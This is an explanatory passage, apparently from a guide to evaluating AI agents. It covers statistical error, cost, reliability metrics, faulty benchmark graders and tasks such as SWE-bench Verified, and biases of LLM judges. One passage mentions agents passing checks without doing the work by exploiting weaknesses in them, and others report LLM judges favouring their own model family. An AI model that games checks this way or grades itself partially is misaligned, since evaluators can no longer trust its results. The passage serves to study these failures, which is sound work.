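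Tasks can form clusters too. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) has 600 requests made by varying 60 originals, so it groups them by original when computing the error. In simulations from *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, intervals computed by resampling only the trials contained the true score 17% of the time. Also resampling the apps' data and appearance raised this to 56%, and resampling the tasks as well raised it to 95%.

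These intervals estimate how the agent would do on other tasks of the same kind. A developer may instead want to know how much the score would change if the same tasks were run again, which *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) reports as a separate "rerun" standard error. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 transcripts of agents on SWE-bench Verified and found that a completion rate from one trial per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run was chosen. An apparent improvement of two or three points may therefore be noise.

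To compare two agents, evaluators should give them the same tasks and use the task-by-task differences to compute an interval for the overall difference. This removes much of the variation caused by differences in task difficulty, but a small difference between agents can still be hard to detect. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reran an unchanged agent on τ²-bench's retail tasks three days later. The completion rate was the same, but the interval for the difference ran from −7.0 to +7.3 points.

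### Cost, time and number of steps

Agents can complete more tasks by spending more, so a completion rate is hard to interpret without the cost. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) showed this in *AI Agents That Matter* using HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. They compared three elaborate agents with several simple strategies. One of these strategies asked the same model again whenever its program failed the example tests, with slightly more randomness each time. The best elaborate agent was not significantly more accurate than this strategy, and one of the three cost over 50 times as much. The models, mostly GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now old, and elaborate designs may help more on harder tasks. But retrying still raises scores wherever an agent can check its own answer, so cost remains worth reporting.

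Cost per trial makes agents that give up early look better. MiniMax-M2.5's 10,140 trials cost Li and colleagues an estimated $59 in total, against $870 for GPT-5.4. But MiniMax-M2.5 cost more per successful trial, at $3.13 against $0.13 for GPT-5.4.

Li and colleagues also divide the total cost by the number of tasks that a model passed all 20 times. GPT-5.6-sol was the cheapest model per success, at $0.127 compared with $0.291 for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra cost less per task passed all 20 times, at $7.45 compared with $9.76. These figures exclude the cost of repairing damage from failed trials, which could easily exceed the price of running the model. Prices also fall over time, so it helps to record the number of tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge) and recalculate the cost later.

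The time an agent takes matters to a waiting customer, and it also affects the completion rate, because most evaluations stop an agent after a fixed period. *ClawsBench* allows 300 to 600 seconds per task for a small, fast model and 900 for larger ones. If every model had the same limit, some of the slower models' failures might only reflect slow responses.

The number of steps is easy to count but hard to interpret. Among the models Li and colleagues tested, GLM-5.1 had the longest transcripts, at 45 messages per trial, and completed 33% of its trials. Claude Opus 5 averaged 27 messages and MiniMax-M2.5 about 26, so the best and the worst completion rates both came from models with short transcripts. Counting a particular kind of step can be more informative. In *BizAgentBench* (2026), one model repeated an identical database look-up an average of 13.7 times in successful runs and 18.5 times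 in failed ones, though some of these repeats may have been deliberate checks.

Cost, time and steps vary between trials of the same task as well as between tasks. *SpatialBench* (2025), which tests agents on biological data, averages each measure over a task's three trials before computing an interval, so that the task remains the unit of analysis.

### Reliability beyond average success

Repeating a task under identical conditions doesn't show how an agent handles a reworded request or a broken tool. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) proposes twelve metrics in four groups, drawing on engineering practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

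| Group | What the metrics compare or count |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions and resource use across repeated trials |
| Robustness | Completion rate after tool failures, changes of data format or reworded instructions, divided by the ordinary rate |
| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence against its actual success, in three ways |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation, and severity of the violations that occur |

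Outcome consistency is the average of $(2p-1)^2$ over tasks, where $p$ is the agent's success rate on each task. The erratic agent scores 0.25 and the steady one scores 1. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the metric is informative only alongside a completion rate. The robustness ratios have a similar limitation, since an agent that completes 10% of tasks both with and without tool failures gets a perfect score.

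Two of the three predictability metrics measure separate abilities, calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. An agent that reports 75% confidence every time and succeeds 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but a supervisor can't use its confidence to choose which work to check. The third metric, the Brier score, reflects both abilities by averaging the squared gap between confidence and outcome.

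Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on the 165 tasks of GAIA, a general assistant benchmark, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Over that period, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low. Agents tended to choose similar actions across trials but in a different order. Most models handled simulated tool failures well, but some did noticeably worse on reworded instructions. Calibration improved in recent models, while discrimination improved only on τ-bench.

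The newest models committed fewer safety violations. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. An LLM judge identified the violations, so the counts include its errors. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity, which runs from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a serious one. An agent therefore scores 0.96 whether it commits four serious violations in 100 tasks or sixteen minor ones. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere can't hide rare but severe failures. The safety score can also hide such failures because it averages severity, so a buyer should ask for the number of serious violations as well.

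The claim about the whole field rests on a narrow basis of two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, and Li and colleagues' later results complicate it. Claude Opus 5 gave mixed results on about a third of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra on about a quarter, compared with two thirds for GPT-5.4. Kimi-K3, another 2026 model, gave mixed results on four fifths. Consistency now seems to differ greatly between leading models, so a buyer can't infer it from a model's release date or completion rate.

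## How often do code-based checks get the outcome wrong?

Every metric in the previous section is calculated as if the check's verdict on each trial were correct, but some verdicts are wrong. A check can reject valid work (a false fail), which lowers the completion rate, or accept work that doesn't serve the task's real purpose (a false pass), which raises it. The task itself can also be faulty, for example if the instructions leave out something the check requires. In that case, both a pass and a fail are weak evidence about the agent.

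False passes are easier to prove than false fails. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that one wrong repair that passes is enough to show that a test is weak. A failed repair proves nothing by itself, because the repair may be wrong or the test may have rejected a correct one. Someone has to decide which, so estimates of false fails depend on who decided and which trials they looked at.

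### Valid work that fails

OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the OSWorld desktop tasks, still grades each task with a script. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 361 of its tasks, and the scripts passed 55.9% of the trials. People checked the verdicts by hand and found no false passes. Among the roughly 159 failures, one annotator found 37 trials that had actually succeeded and another found 35, with 34 in common, so about a fifth of the fail verdicts were wrong. Counting the 34 agreed cases as successes would raise the completion rate from 55.9% to about 65%.

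In some of these trials, the agent reached the goal by a route the script didn't allow for. When asked to change Chrome's language to Korean, it used shell commands instead of the browser's menus, and the script marked the attempt as a failure. In others, the script's list of accepted answers was too short. The agent had to rename a photo after the mountain it showed and chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the list contained only variants such as "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg". Some instructions were ambiguous. One asked for a new column in a table with columns A and B. The agent used column D, but the script checked only column C. AgentRewardBench found that rule-based checks also under-report success on websites.

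CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data from a published scientific paper and asks it to reproduce the results and answer questions about them. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% after changes to the grading and the scaffold (the software around the model). The benchmark's maintainers separate the two effects in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Replacing their standard scaffold with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, raised the score from 42% to 78%, and correcting faults in nine tasks raised it to 95%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from a better scaffold and one third from better grading.

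To allow for small differences in the answers, the maintainers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a range calculated from the results. But when all the runs gave the same number, the range had no width, and the grader rejected answers that differed only slightly. In Anthropic's example, the agent answered 96.12 and the grader expected 96.124991…. Other questions were vague enough to have several valid answers. The maintainers also removed one task that had become impossible because the paper's dataset was no longer online.

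These faults were hard to notice when the benchmark was new and the best agents scored about 20%, but they became obvious once an agent could solve most tasks, sometimes by a valid method the maintainers hadn't expected. For Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, the corrections cut the apparent failure rate from 22% to 5%. When agents can solve nearly all of a benchmark's tasks, faulty grading may account for most of the remaining failures.

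### Work that passes but fails its purpose

A software repair must pass tests, and the project's maintainers must also be willing to merge it, meaning accept it into the code that everyone uses. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the two standards. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed code change.

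METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches (code changes) for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Five models wrote the patches, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main analysis used only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. For each patch, the maintainer either accepted it or requested changes, and gave a reason for any rejection.

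The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They may sometimes have guessed, since AI-written code has recognisable patterns and the human patches were already part of the projects.

Reviewers also vary in their standards. To measure this, METR included 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below test pass rates, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even allowing for the variation between reviewers.

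The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, which had a single reviewer. METR also estimated the task length, measured in human working time, at which each model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on the test results and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. Both figures are rough because the benchmark's tasks span a narrow range of lengths.

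Maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't fix the problem or had bugs, because it broke other code, or because the code was poor, for example verbose or out of line with the project's conventions. Bugs and breakages are false passes, since the tests exist to detect them, but the tests were never meant to measure code quality. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. The mix of reasons also varied by model, with GPT-5 much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models. The 24-point gap therefore reflects both weak tests and requirements that the tests don't cover, so it isn't the tests' error rate.

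METR does not claim that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after review, and better instructions might have solved many of the quality problems. The review was also somewhat artificial, since the decisions were hypothetical, the bug reports were old, and the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, although METR told them that the patches had passed tests. In the models' favour, METR asked the maintainers to ignore the usual requirement that a patch include its own tests. The study covers one benchmark and one agent design, and its newest model dates from 2025, so the gap for current models could be quite different. METR also found that acceptance rates rose more slowly than test scores, but it calls this evidence weak because the result depends on the choice of models.

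Adding stronger tests gives a more direct estimate of functional errors. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) adds tests for parts of the code that the original tests never ran. It also generates plausible but incorrect patches and uses them to find errors that the tests miss. The strengthened tests rejected 19.8% of the previously passing patches from 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified. The top-ranked agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. Some of these rejections may be false fails, since the added tests, like the original ones, can require details that the task doesn't state.

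Agents also sometimes pass a check without doing the work, for instance by exploiting a weakness in it. A high completion rate can therefore be misleading even when the check grades honest attempts correctly.

### Faulty tasks

A grader can apply its rule correctly and still produce a meaningless result if the rule doesn't match the instructions. Anthropic describes tasks in one of METR's benchmarks that asked agents to reach a stated score, while the grader required them to exceed it. The grader therefore penalized agents that aimed for the stated score, as instructed, and favored agents that ignored it.

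*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had screened in 2024. The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required particular implementation details. In 18.8%, they checked for functions that the task description never mentioned, and the remaining 5.1% had other problems.

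These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model was failing. It found 82 faulty tasks, about 16% of the benchmark's 500, and any faults in the other 362 would add to that. Other estimates are lower. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) puts the share at 5 to 10%, based on 14 invalid tasks among 40 that five leading agents had all failed. METR had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, and they found a wrongly rejected patch on only 1 of the 27 tasks. These estimates come from different samples, and reviewers probably also disagree about how much a developer should infer from a short bug report.

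OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks and solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of these tasks, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew about the parameter from the software's later history. A faulty test can reward memory over skill. According to *SLR-Eval* (2026), the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 97% by September 2026. An agent with that score fails only about 15 tasks, so it must pass at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI found faulty. It may have guessed the missing details, inferred them from the surrounding code or remembered them.

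In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a set of longer tasks from a wider range of projects. A day later, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 of its tasks. Lenient tests were the most common fault. OpenAI published its own audit in July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. By then, scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

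An automatic filter examined each task's instructions and tests, along with models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task in its original software environment, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own opinion before they saw the filter's analysis, and classed 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts leave out any broken tasks it missed.

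OpenAI sorts most of the faults into four types. The table gives an example of each.

| Fault | Example | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict test | The task is to show Python type hints in diagrams. The test fails any solution that lacks a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions. | OpenAI |
| Underspecified instructions | The description reports one bug in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three. | OpenAI |
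| Lenient test | Users should be able to register without an email address, but both tests supply one. | *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* |
| Instructions that contradict the test | The value 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so an "is not one of" operator should return true. The test expects false. | *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* |

The engineers' findings differed most from those of the agent-assisted review on lenient tests. The engineers named these as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

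OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and did not name a replacement. OpenAI says the tests are strict because they come from ordinary software projects, where developers write tests to confirm one particular change, not to define what every correct solution must do. It advises model developers to check their results on the benchmark carefully, and wants experienced programmers to build new benchmarks specifically for testing models.

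Datacurve, which makes the competing benchmark DeepSWE, estimated how often SWE-Bench Pro's checks reject correct patches (false fails) and accept incorrect ones (false passes). It ran ten model configurations three times on 30 tasks and had an LLM judge decide which patches were correct. ProPakistani's *New Benchmark Ends Competition Among Leading AI Models* (2026) reports 24% false fails and 8.5% false passes. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports wrong verdicts on about a third of the trials. That matches the sum of the two percentages, so both are probably shares of all trials. Datacurve had an interest in the outcome, and any errors by its judge would also affect the figures.

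Aggarwal and Hu used LLM judges to check every task in both benchmarks, looking only for overly strict tests. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each read the task's description and tests and judged whether every reasonable correct repair would pass. The method flagged a task if both models judged that some would fail. On tasks whose status was already known from human audits and agents' results, it flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. Across the full benchmarks, it flagged 23% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in SWE-Bench Pro. The 4% was measured only on SWE-bench Verified, so the estimate for SWE-Bench Pro is less certain.

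### Repairs and what they leave unsolved

Anthropic recommends a reference solution for every task, a correct result that passes all the checks. It shows that the task is possible and that the grader accepts at least one right answer. Rerunning it periodically would also reveal problems such as CORE-Bench's missing dataset. But it represents only one way of doing the task. Every SWE-bench task has a reference solution, the developers' own fix, and the tests still reject some other valid fixes.

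A reference solution also can't show that a grader rejects wrong work. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran official graders on work they had deliberately spoiled, such as a correct patch with one line missing or a correct set of files with one output corrupted. On some benchmarks, they also deleted a check from the grader to see whether any of their test cases would reveal that it was missing. On Terminal-Bench, the official graders accepted wrong work more often than they rejected correct work, the opposite of what Cui and colleagues found for OSWorld-Verified. Evaluators therefore can't assume that code-based checks are generally too strict or too lenient. Testing a grader with spoiled work helps to show whether it is too lenient, but covers only the mistakes that somebody thought to construct.

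The usual fix for short answers is to accept equivalent forms. A grader could round the expected value to as many decimal places as the agent gives, so that it accepts 96.12 for 96.124991. It would also accept 96, so the instructions need to state the required precision. A list of alternative names solves the mountain problem only if it includes the name the next agent uses.

Loosening a software test is riskier. Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the tests they had flagged as too strict in SWE-bench Verified. The new tests still had to fail the unrepaired code and pass both the reference solution and the patches that had passed before. Of 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the requested fix, 61% passed after the rewrite. Counting them as successes would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to the scores of 30 leading agents, but Aggarwal and Hu treat this as an upper bound. When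 they had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of these patches came from five tasks, and in four of those tasks, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. One rewritten test for a flagged task accepted any absolute file path that named the program, including wrong ones.

An evaluator can instead leave the test alone and add the missing requirement to the instructions, but it is difficult to do this without giving away the solution. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) tried it on SWE-Gym, a set of coding tasks used for training. It accepted a repair only if two models found that the new text didn't leak the solution and the repaired task passed a fresh audit. Of 588 attempted repairs, 184 succeeded. Evaluators can also add too much. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* found that the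 section of added requirements in SWE-Bench Pro's instructions often lists details that no test checks.

Reading transcripts can reveal faults that nobody anticipated, because the reader sees what the agent tried. Anthropic suggests starting with tasks that a strong model never passes in many trials, since these are more often broken than too hard. Reading transcripts takes time, and reading only the failures can bias the score upward, because evaluators will find false fails but miss false passes. They should read a sample of passes too. Even then, careful readers can disagree. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged.

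Every repair also makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. On the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, Opus 4.5 with Claude Code has an automatic score of 77.78% and a manually corrected score of 95.5%, while the other agents have only automatic scores. It would be unfair to compare those with the 95.5%, since some of the other agents' failures may also be grading errors. Evaluators who keep each trial's outcome can regrade it with the repaired check, as Aggarwal and Hu did with published patches, without running the agents again. They can't do this if the instructions have changed, because the earlier agents attempted a different task.

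## How does an LLM judge grade an outcome, and what biases it?

An evaluator who sets up an LLM judge chooses a model and decides what it reads, which question it answers, what standard it applies and how to combine its verdicts. The other decisions can matter more than the choice of model.

### What the judge reads

A judge may receive the agent's final answer, the transcript, screenshots, a record of the final state, or some combination of these. The final answer alone can be enough only if it is the product, as with a research report.

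*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside et al., 2026) tested agents on 133 tasks on a simulated iPhone. Its judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, reads the screenshots, actions and final answer together and returns a single pass-or-fail verdict. A version that assessed each screenshot separately was more lenient and no better at telling success from failure, perhaps because every screen can look reasonable even when the agent never finishes the task.

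### Which question it answers

Judges usually decide whether a trial passed, what score it deserves, or which of two trials is better. A comparison helps a developer choose between two versions of an agent, but the better trial may still have failed. Scores preserve more detail, but judges are less accurate on fine scales. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found that models rating the relevance of search results agreed less with people on a graded scale than on a yes-or-no one. In *Autorubric* (2026), a judge gave the right verdict on factual accuracy in 87% of cases, but on criteria with ordered grades it gave the exact grade in only 38 to 58% of cases. It was usually within one grade, so a scale can still be useful when its grades are meaningful.

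What the judge is asked to rate matters even more. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) compared two judges on about 3,700 customer service transcripts, most of them from τ²-bench. One judge, in the role of an operations supervisor, read the whole transcript, including the tool calls and the customer's goal, and scored the service mainly on whether the agent had followed policy and resolved the request. The other, in the role of a shopper, saw only the conversation and rated how satisfying it felt. Agents had failed 40% of the tasks overall. They had failed in 20% of the conversations that the supervisor approved and in 33% of those that satisfied the shopper.

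Bodhwani and colleagues also report AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Random scoring would give 0.5. The AUROC was 0.73 for the supervisor and 0.49 for the shopper.

The shopper also had less to read, so the question may not explain the whole difference. But people did no better when asked about satisfaction. Three annotators rated 150 of the conversations, and 57.5% of those they found satisfying were failures, almost exactly the failure rate of the whole sample. Satisfaction may well be worth measuring for its own sake, but the evaluators could not use it to tell whether the customer got the refund.

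### Writing a rubric

The simplest standard is none at all, as in the instruction "Rate the quality of this report from 1 to 10." The judge then has to decide what quality means, and may decide differently for the next report. A rubric settles this in advance. Suppose an agent has to write a short report on the German market for home batteries, for a company that may enter it. A rubric could look like this:

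| Criterion | Points | Pass | Fail | Skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market size | 2 | Gives total sales for 2025, in units or euros | Gives no total for 2025, or only a forecast | Never |
| Competitors | 2 | Names at least three companies that sell home batteries in Germany | Names fewer than three | Never |
| Support | 3 | Every figure in the summary appears in the source cited for it | A figure has no source, or its source doesn't contain it | The summary has no figures |
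| Source quality | 1 | Cited sales figures come from official statistics, company accounts or an industry association | A cited sales figure comes from anywhere else | No sales figure has a citation |
| Recommendation | 2 | Advises the company to enter or stay out, and gives a reason | Gives no advice, or no reason for it | Never |

A report that passes everything except "support" scores 7 out of 10. A judge asked only for a rating might also give it a 7, but the reader wouldn't know that the report contained an invented or unsupported figure. The evaluator can also choose to fail any report that contains such a figure.

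*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) requires each such criterion to cover one thing, contain all the information the judge needs, and not penalise a mistake that another criterion already penalises. Together, the criteria should cover everything a good answer needs. The skip condition for source quality prevents a double penalty, since a figure without a citation already fails "support". With the list of acceptable sources, the judge doesn't have to know which German statistics are trustworthy.

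Microsoft's *Building AX evals that actually work* (2026) recommends explicit pass, fail and skip conditions for the same reasons. Its example of a bad criterion is "The code should use proper error handling", which two reviewers would interpret differently. Microsoft's team also stopped asking its judge for total scores, because the totals looked plausible but were wrong. The judge now returns a verdict and the supporting evidence for each check, and code adds up the points. Anthropic advises letting a judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, for example when it can't open a cited source. It helps to count "Unknown" separately from "skip", which means that the criterion doesn't apply.

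*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) tested how much a rubric helps LLM judges grade exam answers. With a rubric, small, cheap judges gave nearly the same scores as the most expensive ones, and the choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores. Without a rubric, scores were higher and differed more between judges. Most of the rubric's benefit came from the official answer it contained, which exams already have. Open-ended reports have no official answer, so a rubric may help less in grading them.

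### One verdict or several

An evaluator can ask the judge to grade every criterion in a rubric in one call or make a separate call for each. Repeating a call reduces random variation, and a majority vote over three calls is common. Repetition can't correct a judge that makes the same mistake every time, as the judge in Im's study often did.

Using several models as judges can cancel out their errors, but only if those errors differ. Bodhwani and colleagues examined pairs of agents whose true success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points. Their best single judge ranked the worse agent higher in 27 of 87 pairs (31%). The average of four judges also misranked 27 pairs, because the judges tended to get the same pairs wrong.

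### Judges that use tools

An Agent-as-a-Judge has its own tools, so it can open a cited page, query the database or inspect the application instead of relying on the transcript.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, built a test for such judges from 516 trials on 155 tasks. The tasks involve web research, changes to files and databases, and office documents. For the file, database and office tasks, software replays the agent's recorded actions to restore the files or applications to the state the agent left them in. The judge then investigates and decides whether the trial succeeded. For these tasks, people checked the correct verdicts, many of which originally came from scripts. Some of the web research verdicts are weaker evidence because they came from a majority vote of six language models.

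Shi and colleagues report the F1 score, which combines both kinds of error:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct passes}}{2 \times \text{correct passes} + \text{false passes} + \text{false fails}}$$

Tools raised GPT-5 mini's score from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge without tools, scored 75.1, which was higher than the weaker GPT-5 mini with tools but lower than DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools.

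F1 flatters lenient judges. Half of the office trials were successes, so a judge that passed every trial without looking would score 66.7 on them. Without tools, GPT-5 mini scored below that on presentations, text documents and spreadsheets alike. The separate error rates are easier to interpret. For DeepSeek-V3.2, they were:

| Type of work | False passes, reading only | False passes, with tools | False fails, reading only | False fails, with tools |
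|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research, broad | 44% | 41% | 30% | 17% |
| Web research, deep | 21% | 36% | 49% | 17% |
| Files | 50% | 49% | 30% | 9% |
| Databases | 70% | 57% | 11% | 6% |
| Presentations | 11% | 11% | 54% | 21% |
| Text documents | 39% | 28% | 25% | 17% |
| Spreadsheets | 33% | 19% | 28% | 21% |

The false-pass rate is the share of unsuccessful work that the judge passed, and the false-fail rate is the share of successful work that it failed. Tools made DeepSeek much better at recognising success but often no better at recognising failure. Even after querying the database, it passed more than half of the failed database trials. GPT-5 mini's results were more mixed, and its false-pass rate on spreadsheets fell from 37% to 9% with tools. The office figures are imprecise because they rest on only 24 to 42 trials of each type.

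Most of DeepSeek's remaining errors came from misreading what a tool returned or from drawing the wrong conclusion from correct evidence. In one task, an agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a new folder, but it left one copy of each in the original folder. The judge found those copies, considered the stricter reading of the instruction, and passed the trial because the agent's interpretation was "defensible".

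More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5 mini scored 76.0 at medium reasoning effort and 73.8 at high. Allowing more rounds of tool use raised scores, especially when the original limit was low. An evaluator with a fixed budget should therefore probably prioritize inspection with tools over extra reasoning. Agent-as-a-Judge agreed almost perfectly with people on 55 programming tasks, but that now looks like a favourable case.

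### Order of presentation

When a judge compares two answers, their order can influence its choice. Norman and colleagues showed 21 judges each pair in both orders and measured how far the win rate for one position was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, which means Qwen chose the answer in the same position about 69% of the time. Most of the leading models of early 2026 had a small bias, but GPT-5.4's was 8.3 points.

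The bias seems to grow when the choice is harder for the judge. The median of 16 judges changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs when the order of the two answers was swapped, but on 17% of pairs from JudgeBench, a harder set whose questions have objectively correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were exceptions and changed their verdicts less often on the harder set.

The standard way to counter order bias is to run each comparison in both orders and declare a tie if the verdicts conflict. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which correcting for order raised judges' consistency from roughly 60% to 85%. Running both orders doubles the number of judge calls, and declaring a tie avoids naming a false winner but doesn't show which output is better. Order bias mainly affects comparisons between agents, because a judge that grades one trial at a time has no pair to put in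 order.

### Length

A longer answer can look more thorough even when the extra text adds nothing. Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that padding could fool all the judges they tested, though it fooled GPT-4 much less often than the others. The effect has since become small in ordinary comparisons. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 (0 means no relationship) between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges. They caution that they used only one set of instructions for comparing answers.

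A judge that doesn't favour long answers may still fail to notice when an answer is too long. The judge in *Autorubric* recognised 70% of the cases of excessive brevity but only 14% of the cases of verbosity. If a report has to be short, checking a word limit with code is more reliable than asking the judge whether the report is concise.

Length bias may be more serious when judges grade agents' transcripts, which also vary in length. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* gave judges the sequences of app calls made by AppWorld agents, without any closing message. The judges treated longer and more complex sequences as signs of success, although some agents had only looked things up and changed nothing. Telling the judges that look-ups alone can't complete such a task did not solve the problem. Shi and colleagues avoided rewarding this kind of shortcut by including long successful trials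 and short failed ones in their test.

### Preference for the judge's own model family

Evaluators often use the same company's models as agent and judge. A judge tends to overrate work by its own model or a close relative, but this is hard to measure because the work may actually be better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that many early studies did not separate this bias from real differences in quality.

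*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tests whether LLM judges favor their own answers by comparing how different judges rank the same medical answer. Qwen's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, yet Qwen still ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did. Hiding the name of the model that wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges evidently respond to something in the text itself, such as familiar phrasing or lines of argument.

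Bodhwani and colleagues measured judges' bias towards agents from their own model family by having Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 score the same conversations on a seven-point scale. GPT-5.5 was stricter overall, but the gap between the two judges' scores was 0.75 points wider for Claude agents than for the others. Some of that difference could come from GPT-5.5 favouring OpenAI's agents, which were in the comparison group. The two judges ranked the 25 agents in nearly the same order, but a 0.75-point difference could easily move an agent across a pass mark. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) found the same tendency in complaint handling, where each of four judges favoured its own family most, though GPT-5 showed the weakest preference.

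Precise criteria do not remove the bias. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave 12 judges yes-or-no criteria that code could verify, such as whether a program would pass a particular test. They then compared how often each judge wrongly passed a criterion for its own work and for other families' work:

$$\text{self-preference ratio} = \frac{\text{share of its own failed criteria that the judge passes}}{\text{average share for unrelated models}}$$

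A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the programming problems, the ratio was about 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5, although GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Difficulty explains part of GPT-5's high ratio. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how hard they were to judge, its ratio was 7 to 15 in three groups and zero in the easiest. A model may make the same error when judging a program as when writing it, so the ratio probably reflects repeated errors as well as preference. On medical conversations, where criteria are more subjective, GPT-5 inflated its own score by about 4 points out of 100.

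The obvious remedy is to use a judge from a different model family than the agents. This works best when all the agents under test come from one family. If they come from several, any single judge may be related to one of them. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also cites evidence that judges favour models that behave similarly to themselves, so a judge from a different company may still be biased towards an agent.

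Pombal and colleagues had a panel of judges, the largest model from each of five families, vote on every criterion of an instruction-following test. Self-preference fell but did not disappear, and accuracy stayed the same or rose. Dropping criteria on which judges often disagreed also reduced self-preference, but more reasoning effort did not. Judges showed considerably more self-preference when choosing between two answers than when applying a rubric.

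### Trust in claims

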